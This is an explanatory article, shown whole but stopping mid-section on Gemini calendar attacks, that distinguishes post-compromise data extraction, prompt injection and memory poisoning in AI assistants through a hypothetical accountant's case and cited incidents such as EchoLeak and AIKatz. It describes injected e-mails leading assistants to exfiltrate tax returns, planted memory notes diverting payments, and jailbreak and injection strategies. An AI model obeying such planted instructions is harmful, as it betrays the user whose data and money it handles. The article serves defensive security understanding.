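# Post-compromise data extraction, prompt injection and memory poisoning: three different threats to AI assistants

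## How an assistant stores and uses information, and what a threat model states

An AI assistant is a large language model combined with software that keeps records about the user, holds credentials for the user's accounts and lets the model act through tools such as a mailbox or a calendar. An attacker who already has the user's access can read what the assistant stores (post-compromise data extraction). An attacker without that access can place instructions in the model's input and get the model to follow them against the user's intent (prompt injection). An attacker can also get false or hostile content into the assistant's long-term records, where it affects later sessions (memory poisoning).

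Maya, a hypothetical accountant, has about forty clients. Her AI assistant reads her email and calendar, keeps notes on each client, and holds access tokens for her email, bookkeeping software and bank.

Maya's laptop is infected with an infostealer, a kind of malware that collects passwords, tokens and selected files and sends them to its operator. It copies a session token, a stored credential that proves a user has already logged in. Without deceiving the model, the thief uses the token to open the assistant as Maya and read her client notes, her old chats and any tax papers the assistant can reach.

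A thief who has no token, password or access to Maya's laptop might instead send her an e-mail that looks like a supplier's query but includes instructions to the assistant. When Maya asks for a summary of the morning's e-mail, the model follows those instructions and forwards two clients' tax returns to an outside address.

Alternatively, Maya has the assistant read a document that a stranger shared with her, and the assistant saves a false note that one client, a building firm, has changed its bank account. Nothing seems to happen for three weeks. Then, in a fresh session, she asks the assistant to prepare a refund to the firm. The assistant retrieves the note, Maya approves the payment, and the money goes to the attacker.

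Maya might describe all three thefts to the police in much the same way, but the remedies hardly overlap. Revoking the token ends the first theft but doesn't remove the false note. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists six mechanisms that people often conflate, including hostile records in memory, transient prompt injection and ordinary malware. All six can cause the same loss of data, but each needs different forensic evidence and defences.

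### One cycle of the assistant's work

A language model works only from its context window, which is the text it receives at one step. This text includes instructions, retrieved memories and tool results. Because the window's length is limited, memory systems store long histories elsewhere for later retrieval, as *InjecMEM* (2026) explains. Records kept from one session to the next are the assistant's long-term memory.

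Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, describe the assistant's work as a four-stage loop in which it retrieves memories, plans, acts and writes to memory. Suppose Maya asks when she last spoke to the building firm and whether she has half an hour free for a call this week.

The software first looks for relevant memories. It turns her request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and compares it with the embedding of every stored record. With $x_t$ for the input at step $t$, $D$ for the database and $e$ for an embedding, the retrieved set is

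$$LTM_t = \{\, d_i \in D : \operatorname{dist}(e_{x_t}, e_{d_i}) \text{ is among the } k \text{ smallest} \,\}$$

At the first step, $x_0$ is Maya's request. At every later step, it is the answer that the last tool returned, so whoever writes that answer also influences which of her memories come up next. Products differ in when they search memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for context in the user's history only when that context is likely to help.

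Then the model plans. It receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt, $P_{sys}$), the recent steps of the session ($STM_t$, for short-term memory), the retrieved records, the descriptions of the available tools and the current input, and it returns an action $a_t$:

$$G(P_{sys}, STM_t, LTM_t, Tools, x_t) \rightarrow a_t$$

The model receives these ingredients as one run of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). A similar flaw has long made SQL injection possible, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

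The action is either a final answer or a tool call. For Maya's request, the model calls the calendar and fills in the parameters itself, possibly using details from the memories it has just received. The calendar's output becomes the next input, and the loop starts again. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or reaches a cap on tool calls. Gao and colleagues report that common agent frameworks set this cap at 5 to 20 calls per request.

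In Matsuoka's division of labour, the model supplies inference and planning, while the surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, supplies the prompts, memory, tools, credentials and approval rules. How much harm a misled model can do therefore depends heavily on the harness. For example, an assistant without permission to send mail could not have forwarded anything after reading Maya's hostile e-mail.

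In the last step, the write, the software appends the input and the action to the session's record. It may also store them in long-term memory, often after summarising them. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) notes that models tend to paraphrase at this step rather than keep the original wording, so a stored record may not resemble the text it came from.

An assistant can also save a memory without the user asking. When ChatGPT's saved memories launched in April 2024, they depended on strong cues in the conversation, such as a request to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds memories from many past chats with no explicit request. The company added this process a year later and has since made it the basis of the whole system. Microsoft points out that memory events usually don't coincide with the user's actions, which disrupts the usual arrangement in which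 a person checks what the software does. Maya was probably not watching when the note about the bank account appeared.

### Where the data rests

The context window holds Maya's data for less time than any other place it is stored, and its text comes from the most sources. The developer writes the system prompt, Maya writes her request, the memory system adds records and each tool adds its results. Anyone who can get an e-mail into her inbox can therefore put text in the window, provided the assistant opens the message. But normally only the model, the software around it and whoever runs them can read the window.

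Maya's assistant writes to both long-term memory and chat history as it works. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a conversation does not automatically delete a memory from it. To remove a fact, Maya would have to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it, and any file or connected app that also contains it. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. She can read and correct a summary of what the system remembers, though the summary may not cover everything.

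Other customers normally cannot reach either store. Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory supplier Mem0 tie each user's long-term memory to an identifier that no other user can reach. An employer may have access, however. Microsoft applies the same security and compliance policies to the memories of its 365 Copilot assistant as to other mailbox data, and records each memory update in audit logs that the employer's security staff can query.

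Configuration files and token stores are easiest to see in an assistant that people run on their own machines, such as OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists what the program keeps on disk:

- a configuration file that may contain tokens;
- stores of credentials, including the access and refresh tokens for connected services;
- session transcripts, which can contain private messages, pasted secrets and the output of tools.

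The recommended file permissions let only the user's own operating-system account read or write the main configuration file. But these permissions also give any program running under Maya's account, including malware, the same access she has. OpenClaw warns that any process or user with filesystem access can read the transcripts, and tells operators to "treat disk access as the trust boundary".

The token store matters most to a thief because its contents open other accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that OpenClaw kept login tokens and API keys in unencrypted files, and warned that anyone who could read them could take over accounts. OpenClaw has since moved some of these credentials into local databases. It also recommends full-disk encryption, which protects a laptop that is switched off but does little once it is running. The provider of a hosted assistant usually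 keeps the tokens for connected services, but Maya's browser still holds the session token for the assistant's own site, which was all the thief in the first case needed.

Only the user or an administrator should write an assistant's configuration, but settings files can also arrive with a copied project folder, or a tool may write them. OpenClaw therefore blocks such files from setting provider credentials or redirecting the assistant's traffic.

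### The four fields of a threat model

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the terms security work uses for what an attack damages. NIST's glossary entry *information security* defines the field as protection that provides all three. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *CIA Triad* defines each one. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. Availability means timely and reliable access.

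The thief with the token violated the confidentiality of Maya's data, and the false note violated its integrity. An attacker who kept the assistant too busy to answer would have violated its availability. The hostile e-mail is harder to classify because it made the assistant do something Maya had not asked for, which violated integrity, and then send out her clients' papers, which violated confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues list violations of all three kinds under indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in content that the assistant retrieves. Knowing which property was violated is therefore not enough to identify the type of attack.

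*Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a NIST draft, describes data-centric threat modelling, a form of risk assessment that models attack and defence for selected data within a system. Starting from the data suits an assistant well, because the same client's details can sit in a memory, an old chat and the context window at once. In January 2025, NIST still planned to finalise the draft.

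Four fields are enough to describe an attack on such data. The attacker position is what the attacker controls or can reach before the attack starts, such as a web page, a connected tool, an account or a device. A precondition is something that must already be true for the attack to work. The capability is what the attacker can do from that position once the attack starts. The goal is the result the attacker wants, usually a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

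People tend to confuse position with precondition. In the e-mail case, the sender's position is only the ability to reach Maya's inbox. The preconditions are that the assistant reads incoming mail and has permission to forward it. These are part of Maya's set-up, and she could change them without knowing that the sender exists.

Gao and colleagues give a full example of a threat model in their study of memory extraction, in which an attacker without the user's access makes an assistant disclose stored records. The attacker develops a malicious tool, offers it through a public marketplace, and can later change its behaviour on the server. The preconditions are that the victim's assistant has adopted the tool and retrieves memories automatically. The attacker can craft the tool's responses and use the assistant as an ordinary customer, and the goal is to collect as many different records as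 possible. They also vary two further preconditions, how often users trigger the tool and whether they stay in the same session afterwards, because an attack that works when the tool is used constantly may achieve little when the user calls it once and then starts a new session.

A good threat model also states what the attacker lacks. The attacker in the Gao study cannot see the model's parameters, its prompts or the memory database. *InjecMEM* studies memory poisoning by an attacker with no read or edit access to the memory store. OpenClaw's designers assume one trusted operator for each installation and state that the product offers no security boundary between hostile users who share one. An attack by a co-user may well succeed, but it is outside their threat model.

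### Two meanings of "compromise"

The field uses the word "compromise" in "post-compromise data extraction" in two ways. The older use concerns data and access to it, and even this use is loosely defined. NIST's entry for *compromise* lists nine definitions, ranging from the disclosure of classified data to the modification of a device to gain unauthorised access.

Writers on AI security also apply the word "compromise" to what the model reads or remembers. Microsoft says compromised memory can trigger behaviour outside its original context. The "latent compromise" in Matsuoka's title is a dormant condition in a model's weights, memory or harness. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to the agent itself, and distinguishes the risks posed by compromised agents from those posed by malicious users and environments.

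Under the wider usage, the hostile e-mail compromises Maya's assistant as soon as the model follows the instructions in it, so forwarding the tax returns counts as post-compromise data extraction. The term then covers nearly every theft of data through an assistant. It also misleads whoever has to clean up, because the sender of that e-mail holds no token and logging Maya out everywhere would not help.

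Compromise here therefore means only unauthorised control of the user's account, session, device or storage. A model misled by injected text is manipulated, not compromised. The false note is not a compromise either, because the attacker got the assistant to write it and never controlled the store. If a thief had logged in with Maya's token and typed the note into her memory settings, that would have been a compromise followed by memory poisoning, and an incident report should record both. Exfiltration, the transfer of data to a place the attacker controls, can follow a compromise or a manipulation, so it does not by itself identify the type of threat.

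With the word fixed in this way, the three classes fill the four fields as follows.

| Class | Attacker position | Preconditions | Capability | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-compromise data extraction | Controls the user's account, session, device or storage | An earlier compromise; useful data in store or within reach | Read the stores directly, or query the assistant as the user | Obtain the data (confidentiality) |
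| Prompt injection | Controls text that enters the model's input, such as an e-mail, a web page or a typed prompt | The text reaches the context window and the model follows it | Steer answers and tool calls within the assistant's permissions | Any of the three losses, often through an action the user did not ask for |
| Memory poisoning | Controls content or interactions that the assistant may turn into memories | The assistant saves the content and retrieves it in a later session | Place a lasting record in long-term memory | Change what the assistant tells the user or does later (integrity first) |

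## Data extraction after a compromise

In post-compromise data extraction, an attacker uses access gained in an earlier compromise to read what the assistant stores or can reach. Like the thief who held Maya's session token, the attacker already has the user's access and doesn't have to trick anyone. Some of these thefts don't even require the model to be running.

An attack belongs to this class regardless of how the machine was first compromised. *Signing in without actually signing in*, a study of stolen login data by Okta, a company that sells login software, includes a victim who had downloaded a doctored copy of the game *Hearts of Iron IV*. Field Effect, a security company, describes an infection in which a coding agent ran the commands that fetched the malware. In both cases, the extraction starts only once the malware is on the machine. In *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*,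 Rubín writes that the infostealers his team at Gen Digital tracks exploit no flaw in any AI model or agent. He says the change is that devices now hold more valuable information in predictable places.

The definition covers only reading, so a thief who uses Maya's session just to run up a bill has stolen a service rather than extracted data. This distinction matters when weighing the evidence, because many thieves who took AI accounts in 2026 seem to have wanted free computing more than anybody's secrets.

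A thief can read the data by copying files from the device, opening the account with a stolen token, or asking the assistant questions.

### Copying files from the device

To copy an assistant's files, an attacker needs malware running under the user's operating-system account. The assistant must also store its records on that machine in a form the user's programs can open, which OpenClaw does by design.

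In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, reported a live case. The malware had taken these files from a victim's OpenClaw installation:

- openclaw.json, the main configuration file, with the victim's e-mail address, the location of the workspace and a token for OpenClaw's gateway;
- device.json, with the public and private keys that identify the victim's device to the rest of the system;
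- soul.md, which sets out how the assistant should behave;
- AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, which Hudson Rock describes as memory files.

The gateway token would let a thief connect to the victim's assistant from outside if the victim had left the relevant network port open. The thief could also use it to impersonate the victim's software in requests to the gateway. With the private key, a thief could sign messages as the victim's device and perhaps get past checks meant to admit only trusted devices. Hudson Rock does not report that anyone used the token or the key in these ways.

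Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer that criminals have used since 2018. The malware had no module for OpenClaw and didn't need one, because a general file-grabbing routine collected the OpenClaw files while searching the disk for certain file extensions and directory names. Hudson Rock gives OpenClaw's own directory as an example of such a name, which is somewhat at odds with its view that the malware may have been after standard passwords and keys and collected the rest by chance.

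The files clearly left the machine, but what the thief learned from them is much less certain. Hudson Rock infers that the memory files "likely contain" private messages, daily logs and calendar entries because soul.md encourages the assistant to read and organise freely. It then used its own AI system to project how a criminal could combine the tokens, keys and personal details to take over the victim's digital identity.

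Hudson Rock expected malware developers to add dedicated modules for AI assistants, and by October some had added something similar. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) covers a report by the security company Symantec on Aoki, an infostealer that researchers first saw earlier that year. The first versions collected data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. Newer versions also take login and session files for Claude, ChatGPT, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and several other assistants.

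The malware that targets assistants on purpose seems to take less of their memory than the general-purpose malware took by accident. According to 一色's *AIコーディングのAPIキーが狙われている OpenCodeのキー流出とインフォスティーラー「Aoki」から学ぶ対策*, a Japanese analysis of the same report, Aoki mainly collects credentials and session files, although the local database of the coding tool Cursor may also hold fragments of chats and code. Symantec's explanation is that a thief can profit directly from an AI key by reselling it or running up usage on the victim's account. Symantec doesn't say how many victims there were or how anyone used the stolen credentials.

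Other infostealers target the history as well as the keys. Rubín's team found collection rules that name the folders of Claude, Cline, Codex, Continue, Cursor and OpenCode, where the malware may find conversation databases and past prompts alongside the tokens. Many infostealers fetch such rules from their operator's server, so targeting another assistant can be as simple as adding a path to a list. Over three months, Gen Digital's software detected two of these families, Amatera and Remus, among tens of thousands of the Windows users it protects. Rubín warns that the two counts may overlap and that they measure detections, not successful thefts.

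Microsoft had the same problem with Recall, a Windows feature announced in May 2024 that regularly saves images of the screen so that users can search for things they saw earlier. Within weeks of the announcement, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont showed that a preview version kept the text from those images in a plain database, which malware running as the user could copy. Microsoft postponed the launch, made the feature optional, encrypted the records and required users to confirm their identity before opening them. It released the reworked version in April 2025. Like full-disk encryption, these changes give less protection to records that the user has open while malware is running.

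Copying files leaves few traces. The originals stay in place, and the assistant's logs don't show the copying because the malware opens the files through the operating system. Security software may notice a program reading many files in quick succession, but Field Effect points out that coding agents routinely do this, and also download and run scripts, so the theft can look like ordinary work. The owner of the OpenClaw installation may have had no sign of the theft until the files were found among data a criminal had stolen.

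### Opening the account with a stolen token

A thief who has stolen Maya's token no longer needs access to her machine. The thief can use the token from anywhere, without entering a password or a second factor, as long as it is still valid and the service accepts it from an unfamiliar device. The thief then sees the same chats, saved memories and uploaded documents that Maya sees when she logs in.

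How long a thief can use a stolen token depends on its type. According to Rubín, access tokens work until they expire, but a thief can sometimes keep access by exchanging a refresh token for new access tokens. Most of the signed tokens that Okta examined lasted an hour at most, but malware can also steal the longer-lived refresh tokens used to generate them.

Attackers can also extract data from desktop apps, not just the browser. In *AIKatz*, Kupchik (2025) showed that an attacker who has infected a machine can harvest credentials from the desktop apps of AI assistants and use them to open and manipulate the victim's conversations. He calls this post-breach exploitation, and MITRE has since added it to its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The RSA Conference programme entry for a talk on the work lists Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot on Windows among the affected apps, and uploaded documents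 among the data an attacker could reach. In *The Space Race*, Lumia Security repeated the attack against Antigravity, Google's coding tool, by taking tokens from the running program's memory. On a Mac, the researchers also got them through a port the program had left exposed. Encrypting the copy on disk would not have stopped the researchers, because a running app has to hold its token in usable form somewhere.

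AIKatz is a demonstration by researchers. Okta has the best figures for estimating how many tokens criminals actually hold. It examined a batch of stolen data that someone gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026 as a free sample to attract subscribers. The batch came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries.

| Provider | Different login tokens | Not yet expired on 2 August | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
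| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |

Okta concludes that most of the infected machines had AI-related tokens. That is true only if Google's tokens are included, and Google uses one login for all its services, so the owner of such a token may never have opened Gemini. Anthropic's figures are easier to interpret, since people log in there mainly to use Claude. About 7 per cent of the machines had an Anthropic token, and about 29 per cent of those tokens had not expired. Okta counted OpenAI's tokens separately because most of them are in an encrypted format that only OpenAI can read. It found 2,937 login tokens in that format, most of them from OpenAI, and a thief can present such a token without being able to read it.

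An unexpired token may still fail. Okta notes that some employers watch these dumps and lock any account that appears in them, and others accept connections only from known network addresses. Okta did not try the tokens, so the table gives an upper limit on how many accounts the buyers could have opened.

At the end of August 2026, Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that Anthropic had begun locking users out of Claude because infostealers had taken their login sessions. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* gives details from the company's email to affected users. Anthropic named six infostealer families, five on Windows and one on a small number of Macs. None was built specifically to target Claude. The malware had copied session cookies from users' browsers along with other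 data. Anthropic ended the sessions, removed the saved payment cards and refunded the charges it could tie to the thefts.

According to the e-mail, the sign of a compromise was a usage limit that seemed to refill and then drain while the owner wasn't using Claude. The attackers were using up other people's subscriptions. Engadget describes a trade in which resellers pool stolen accounts and sell access to AI services well below the normal price. Okta cites a company that received a bill of nearly $1 million after a theft of this kind, and a software architect who received one for $25,000.

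Every hijacked session gave its holder the means to read the victim's chats, but Paubox's *Infostealer malware lets hackers hijack Claude user accounts* points out that Anthropic has not disclosed how many accounts were affected or what the attacker did with the access. Someone reselling cheap computing has little reason to read the conversations of what may be thousands of strangers. The case is therefore good evidence that criminals hold working sessions for AI assistants in some quantity, but only weak evidence that they use them to extract data. Victims still have to assume that their chats were read, because nobody can show them otherwise.

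A break-in at a provider can have the same purpose. In October 2026 the company behind OpenCode, a coding agent, said that intruders had got into an old system it was retiring and might have taken the keys that customers had stored there for other AI services. According to 一色, the company said 1.4 per cent of that hosted service's users were affected. Some customers then complained of charges they didn't recognise. Because the provider stored the keys, the intruders didn't need to infect any customer's laptop.

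A stolen session leaves more traces than a copied file because the thief has to go through the provider's website. Gridinsoft, which sells anti-malware software, advises Claude users to check the list of active sessions in their settings for devices they don't recognise. Unexplained usage and payments are other signs, so a thief who only reads old chats is harder to detect. Reading Maya's chats would send no new requests to the model, so it wouldn't count towards her usage limit, and the only trace might be one more entry in a session list that she never checks.

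### Asking the assistant

The third method uses the assistant's own ability to search and summarize. With Maya's session open, the thief could ask which clients are expecting a refund and where she keeps their bank details, and the assistant would search her notes, e-mail and bookkeeping and write a summary. This requires a working session and an assistant connected to data worth searching. The request doesn't look hostile, because Maya could have made it herself.

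Pen Test Partners' *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* describes security testers' simulated break-ins at organisations that use SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, with Copilot, an assistant that can search it. Many of these organisations did not realise that each SharePoint site now came with a ready-made Copilot agent. The testers used these agents as a better search engine, including to look for passwords and other secrets employees had left in documents.

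Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an intruder who takes over an employee's account can now have Copilot map what the account can open, because Copilot has the permissions of whoever is logged in. Intruders used to spend a long time doing this by hand or with special tools, and they left a trail of access records that a competent security team could notice. Varonis sells data-security software, which is a reason for some caution about how much quieter the new method is.

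Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) objects that the ready-made agents create no vulnerability, because each one searches only its own site and Copilot can show an intruder only what the account could already open. Agents that employees build may be a bigger problem, depending on what information they use and whether the hijacked account can run them. The article concedes that Copilot "undoubtedly makes it much easier for attackers to search".

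Both sides mostly agree on the facts but differ on what should count as a risk. With Copilot, an intruder can open the same documents as before but finds more of them before someone notices or the session expires. An employee at a large firm may have access to thousands of files that she has never opened, including some that a colleague shared too widely by mistake. Those files were never well protected, but finding them used to take patience. An intruder gains less from an assistant like Maya's, with one user and forty clients, because someone patient could read her files in a day or two without help.

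Questioning the assistant also leaves a record that copying files would not. An assistant normally saves its chats, so the thief's requests would appear in Maya's history beside her own unless the thief deleted them. Any surviving chats would be strong evidence for an investigator because they show what the thief wanted to know and what the assistant answered.

### What an assistant adds to an ordinary break-in

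Thieves read people's e-mail long before AI assistants existed. One change is that an assistant gathers the material in one place. Rubín compares a stolen browser cookie, which gets a thief into an account, with an assistant's folder, which may also contain the owner's name, current projects and the systems connected to them. A programmer's chat history can describe the structure of a company's software, its known weaknesses and the people responsible for it, which an intruder might otherwise spend days working out. People also paste passwords into chats when something isn't working.

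The other change is in what a thief can afford to read. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, begin with a toy formula for a criminal whose only aim is money:

$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per victim} \times \text{number of victims}) - \text{cost of developing the attack}$$

A criminal with a million victims has to treat them all alike because reading each person's files by hand takes too long. Ransomware therefore encrypts everyone's files and demands a payment for their return, even though many victims would pay more to keep something else on the machine private. If a language model can read the files, the criminal can make more profit from each victim without attacking fewer people.

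The researchers assumed an attacker who already runs code on someone's computer, and measured what models could find in the kinds of material such a computer holds. For this material, they mainly used half a million e-mails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. They compared the models with conventional tools that search for sensitive data by pattern and keyword.

| Task | Conventional tools | Language model |
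|---|---|---|
| Passwords in the Enron e-mails | Slightly more than 300, at just under 70% precision | Over 600, at over 95% precision |
| Passwords in 1,000 documents translated into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin | 21, less than a tenth of the English result | Within 6% across all the languages |
| Social security numbers in 83,741 scanned pages of files on the Kennedy assassination | 142 | 708 |

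Precision is the share of reported items that really were passwords. The models had much higher precision, but searching the e-mails with the cheapest suitable ones cost roughly $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional search. The researchers estimate that a criminal would gain by using a model if each password were worth more than 40 cents, or each credit card number more than $4.48.

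Searching for passwords only improves on an old technique, so the researchers also ran a harder test. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of one employee's e-mails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that employee was writing to. In one case it correctly worked out that the employee was having an affair with a colleague. Nobody had stated this in any message, so the model had to notice that one woman wrote about groceries and errands while another arranged secret meetings. A blackmailer would want this kind of information, and no keyword search could have found it. However, only this model did the task reliably, and running it over all 150 employees would have cost several thousand dollars.

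The researchers also tested the method on 540 photos that one of them had taken with a phone during 2024. The models recovered relatives' names, dates of birth and addresses from scanned documents, and private medical information from an invoice. But when the researchers searched a million random images from the web, the model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, and only 12 of them were. At about a cent an image, that search would cost roughly $10,000, or more than $800 for each useful image, so a criminal would lose money on it.

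These results are an imperfect guide to what a thief could do in 2026. Models now cost less to use than they did in the experiments, which helps the attacker. GPT-4o mini, the cheap model in the e-mail test, already found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price. However, the e-mails are more than twenty years old, and the researchers warn that people now send fewer passwords by e-mail, so a thief today might find fewer. None of the experiments used an assistant's memory, so they probably understate the problem. Maya's assistant has been reading her correspondence for months and writing notes on each client. Someone who steals those notes gets the assistant's conclusions without paying a model to reach them again.

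Criminals have since begun to do this. *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims* (Sims, 2026) describes Volta-Autodoxer, malware that the security company Cisco Talos analysed that autumn. After stealing passwords and cookies, as infostealers usually do, it uses the victim's Gmail session to look for shopping and food-delivery receipts, from which it confirms a home address. It then sends the evidence to a commercial language model, which writes an assessment of the victim as a target. The operators can then rank their victims by how much money each is likely to bring in.

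The malware here searches the victim's mail, unlike in the case of the hijacked Claude sessions. However, the attacker supplies the AI, and the victim need not use an assistant. Not every such tool goes this far. BlackFog (2026) examined Bee Stealer, whose operators use AI to write short profiles of victims from stolen login data, and found no evidence that the AI reads the documents the malware collects. The profiles help an operator decide which accounts to try first, before the sessions expire. BlackFog's test machine had hardly any browser data, and the resulting profile contained little beyond the country.

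A thief who steals the assistant's tokens for other services can also keep reading data from those services after they stop using the assistant. Many assistants connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and the settings for each connection may include a password or key. Rubín lists code repositories, databases, ticketing systems and cloud services among the systems a stolen settings file might give access to. Symantec makes a similar point about the tokens that Aoki takes. Some connections would not work for the thief because they use credentials that expire quickly, keep them in protected storage, or ask the user to approve each new login.

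### What was never stored, and what revoking cannot undo

Storing less data limits what a thief can take. If Maya's assistant had never kept her old chats, the stolen token would have given access to an almost empty account, though the thief could still have asked the assistant to search whatever it was connected to. Rubín therefore considers reducing what an assistant retains as important as encrypting it. Encryption gives little protection if the key is stored beside the database, or if the application decrypts everything for any program running as the user.

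Revoking access prevents only further extraction. When Anthropic ended the hijacked Claude sessions, whoever held them could no longer open chats, but they kept any they had already copied. If the malware is still on the laptop, even that protection may be brief. Engadget points out that the next login creates a new cookie for the same attacker to collect, so Anthropic told users to clean the machine before signing in again. Maya would have to do the same, then change her passwords from another device and disconnect each connected service separately.

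Some of the data Maya lost does not expire. Okta found that 17.7 per cent of the 44,791 signed tokens in its sample, which came from many kinds of websites, contained a readable name, e-mail address or phone number. The tokens soon become worthless, but those details stay useful to anyone planning a convincing fraud. A list of Maya's forty clients, with what each of them earns and owes, would be useful in the same way.

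## Prompt injection

Maya's second theft relies on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions placed in its input against the intent of the user or operator. The sender of the hostile e-mail has no password, token or malware.

Direct prompt injection comes from the person typing, such as a customer who talks a shop's chatbot into a discount the shop never authorised, and the victim is usually the operator. In indirect injection, such as the e-mail to Maya, the victim is usually the user. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an indirect attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent, and only has to place text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an e-mail, a document or a database record.

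### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

SQL injection also comes from mixing data with commands, so engineers who know that older problem may expect a similar fix for prompt injection. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C calls the comparison dangerous for this reason.

Developers can use a parameterised query to separate database commands from data. The program fixes the command in advance, leaving gaps for the user's text, which it supplies separately. The database never runs that text as a command, whatever it contains.

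A language model has nothing like those gaps. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, including both Maya's request and the stranger's e-mail. Developers can put markers around retrieved content and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. But the markers are also text, and training only makes the model likely to ignore those instructions. Attackers take advantage of this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks from a public competition into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy imitated the model's own reasoning. Imitating the formatting that separates one speaker's text from another's also worked comparatively well against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

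David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded much the same that month. Large improvements are still possible, and a model that used to follow one hostile instruction in five might come to follow one in a thousand. But training only makes attacks less likely to succeed, without the guarantee that a parameterised query gives against SQL injection, and an attacker can keep sending e-mails for free.

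### Jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. The jailbreaker is normally the user, who wants the answer.

A prompt injection attack can use a request that would normally be allowed. Forwarding two tax returns is ordinary work for an accountant's assistant, and it is an attack here only because the request came from a stranger instead of Maya. A model that reliably refuses to help with weapons may therefore still forward the tax returns. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model lists resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to prompt injection as separate improvements.

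Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap. A user who types instructions that override the operator's safety rules is doing both at once. But a jailbreaker can usually read each refusal and try again in the same conversation, while an attacker who e-mails Maya doesn't normally see how her assistant responded. Being able to retry helps a great deal. VentureBeat cites tests of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo in which jailbreak success rose from 4.3 per cent to 78.5 per cent over several turns.

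### The confused deputy

David C would rather treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. Maya's assistant can read her files and send mail from her account. The stranger can't do these things directly, but gets the assistant to do them by writing to Maya.

The thief with Maya's session token needs no confused deputy, because the service already treats the thief as Maya.

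In conventional software, a programmer can fix a confused deputy by, for example, making the program check on whose behalf it is acting before it uses its authority. A model can't make that check reliably because it has no dependable record of which words came from whom. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, including Maya's mail, bookkeeping and bank in this example.

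### The five links of an indirect attack

An indirect attack causes harm only if five things happen in order, as they did before Maya's loss. A model following a stranger's instructions is not enough by itself.

| Link | In Maya's case | What would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The message reaches her inbox | A mail filter rejects it |
| Reading | She asks for a summary, and the message enters the context window | The assistant summarises only mail from known clients |
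| Following | The model acts on the instructions | The model treats them as part of the message and goes on summarising |
| Permission | The assistant can open tax returns and send mail | The assistant can read mail but not send it |
| Effect or exit | The returns go to an outside address | The software holds mail to new addresses until Maya approves it |

Blocking any step stops this attack because each step depends on the one before, but a different attack using the same e-mail might still work. For example, if the assistant couldn't send mail, the instructions could still make it give Maya a false summary, which requires only permission to answer her.

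Prompt injection can also leak data without a tool for sending messages. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could e-mail an employee instructions meant for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it would retrieve the e-mail along with internal material and follow the instructions, putting confidential details into the web address of an image. Loading the image would send those details to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

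### Calendar invitations against Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked the live versions of Google's Gemini assistant on the web, phones and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker sends the victim an e-mail, calendar invitation or shared document containing instructions, often just in the subject line. When the victim later asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as what meetings are coming up, Gemini reads the planted instructions along with everything else.

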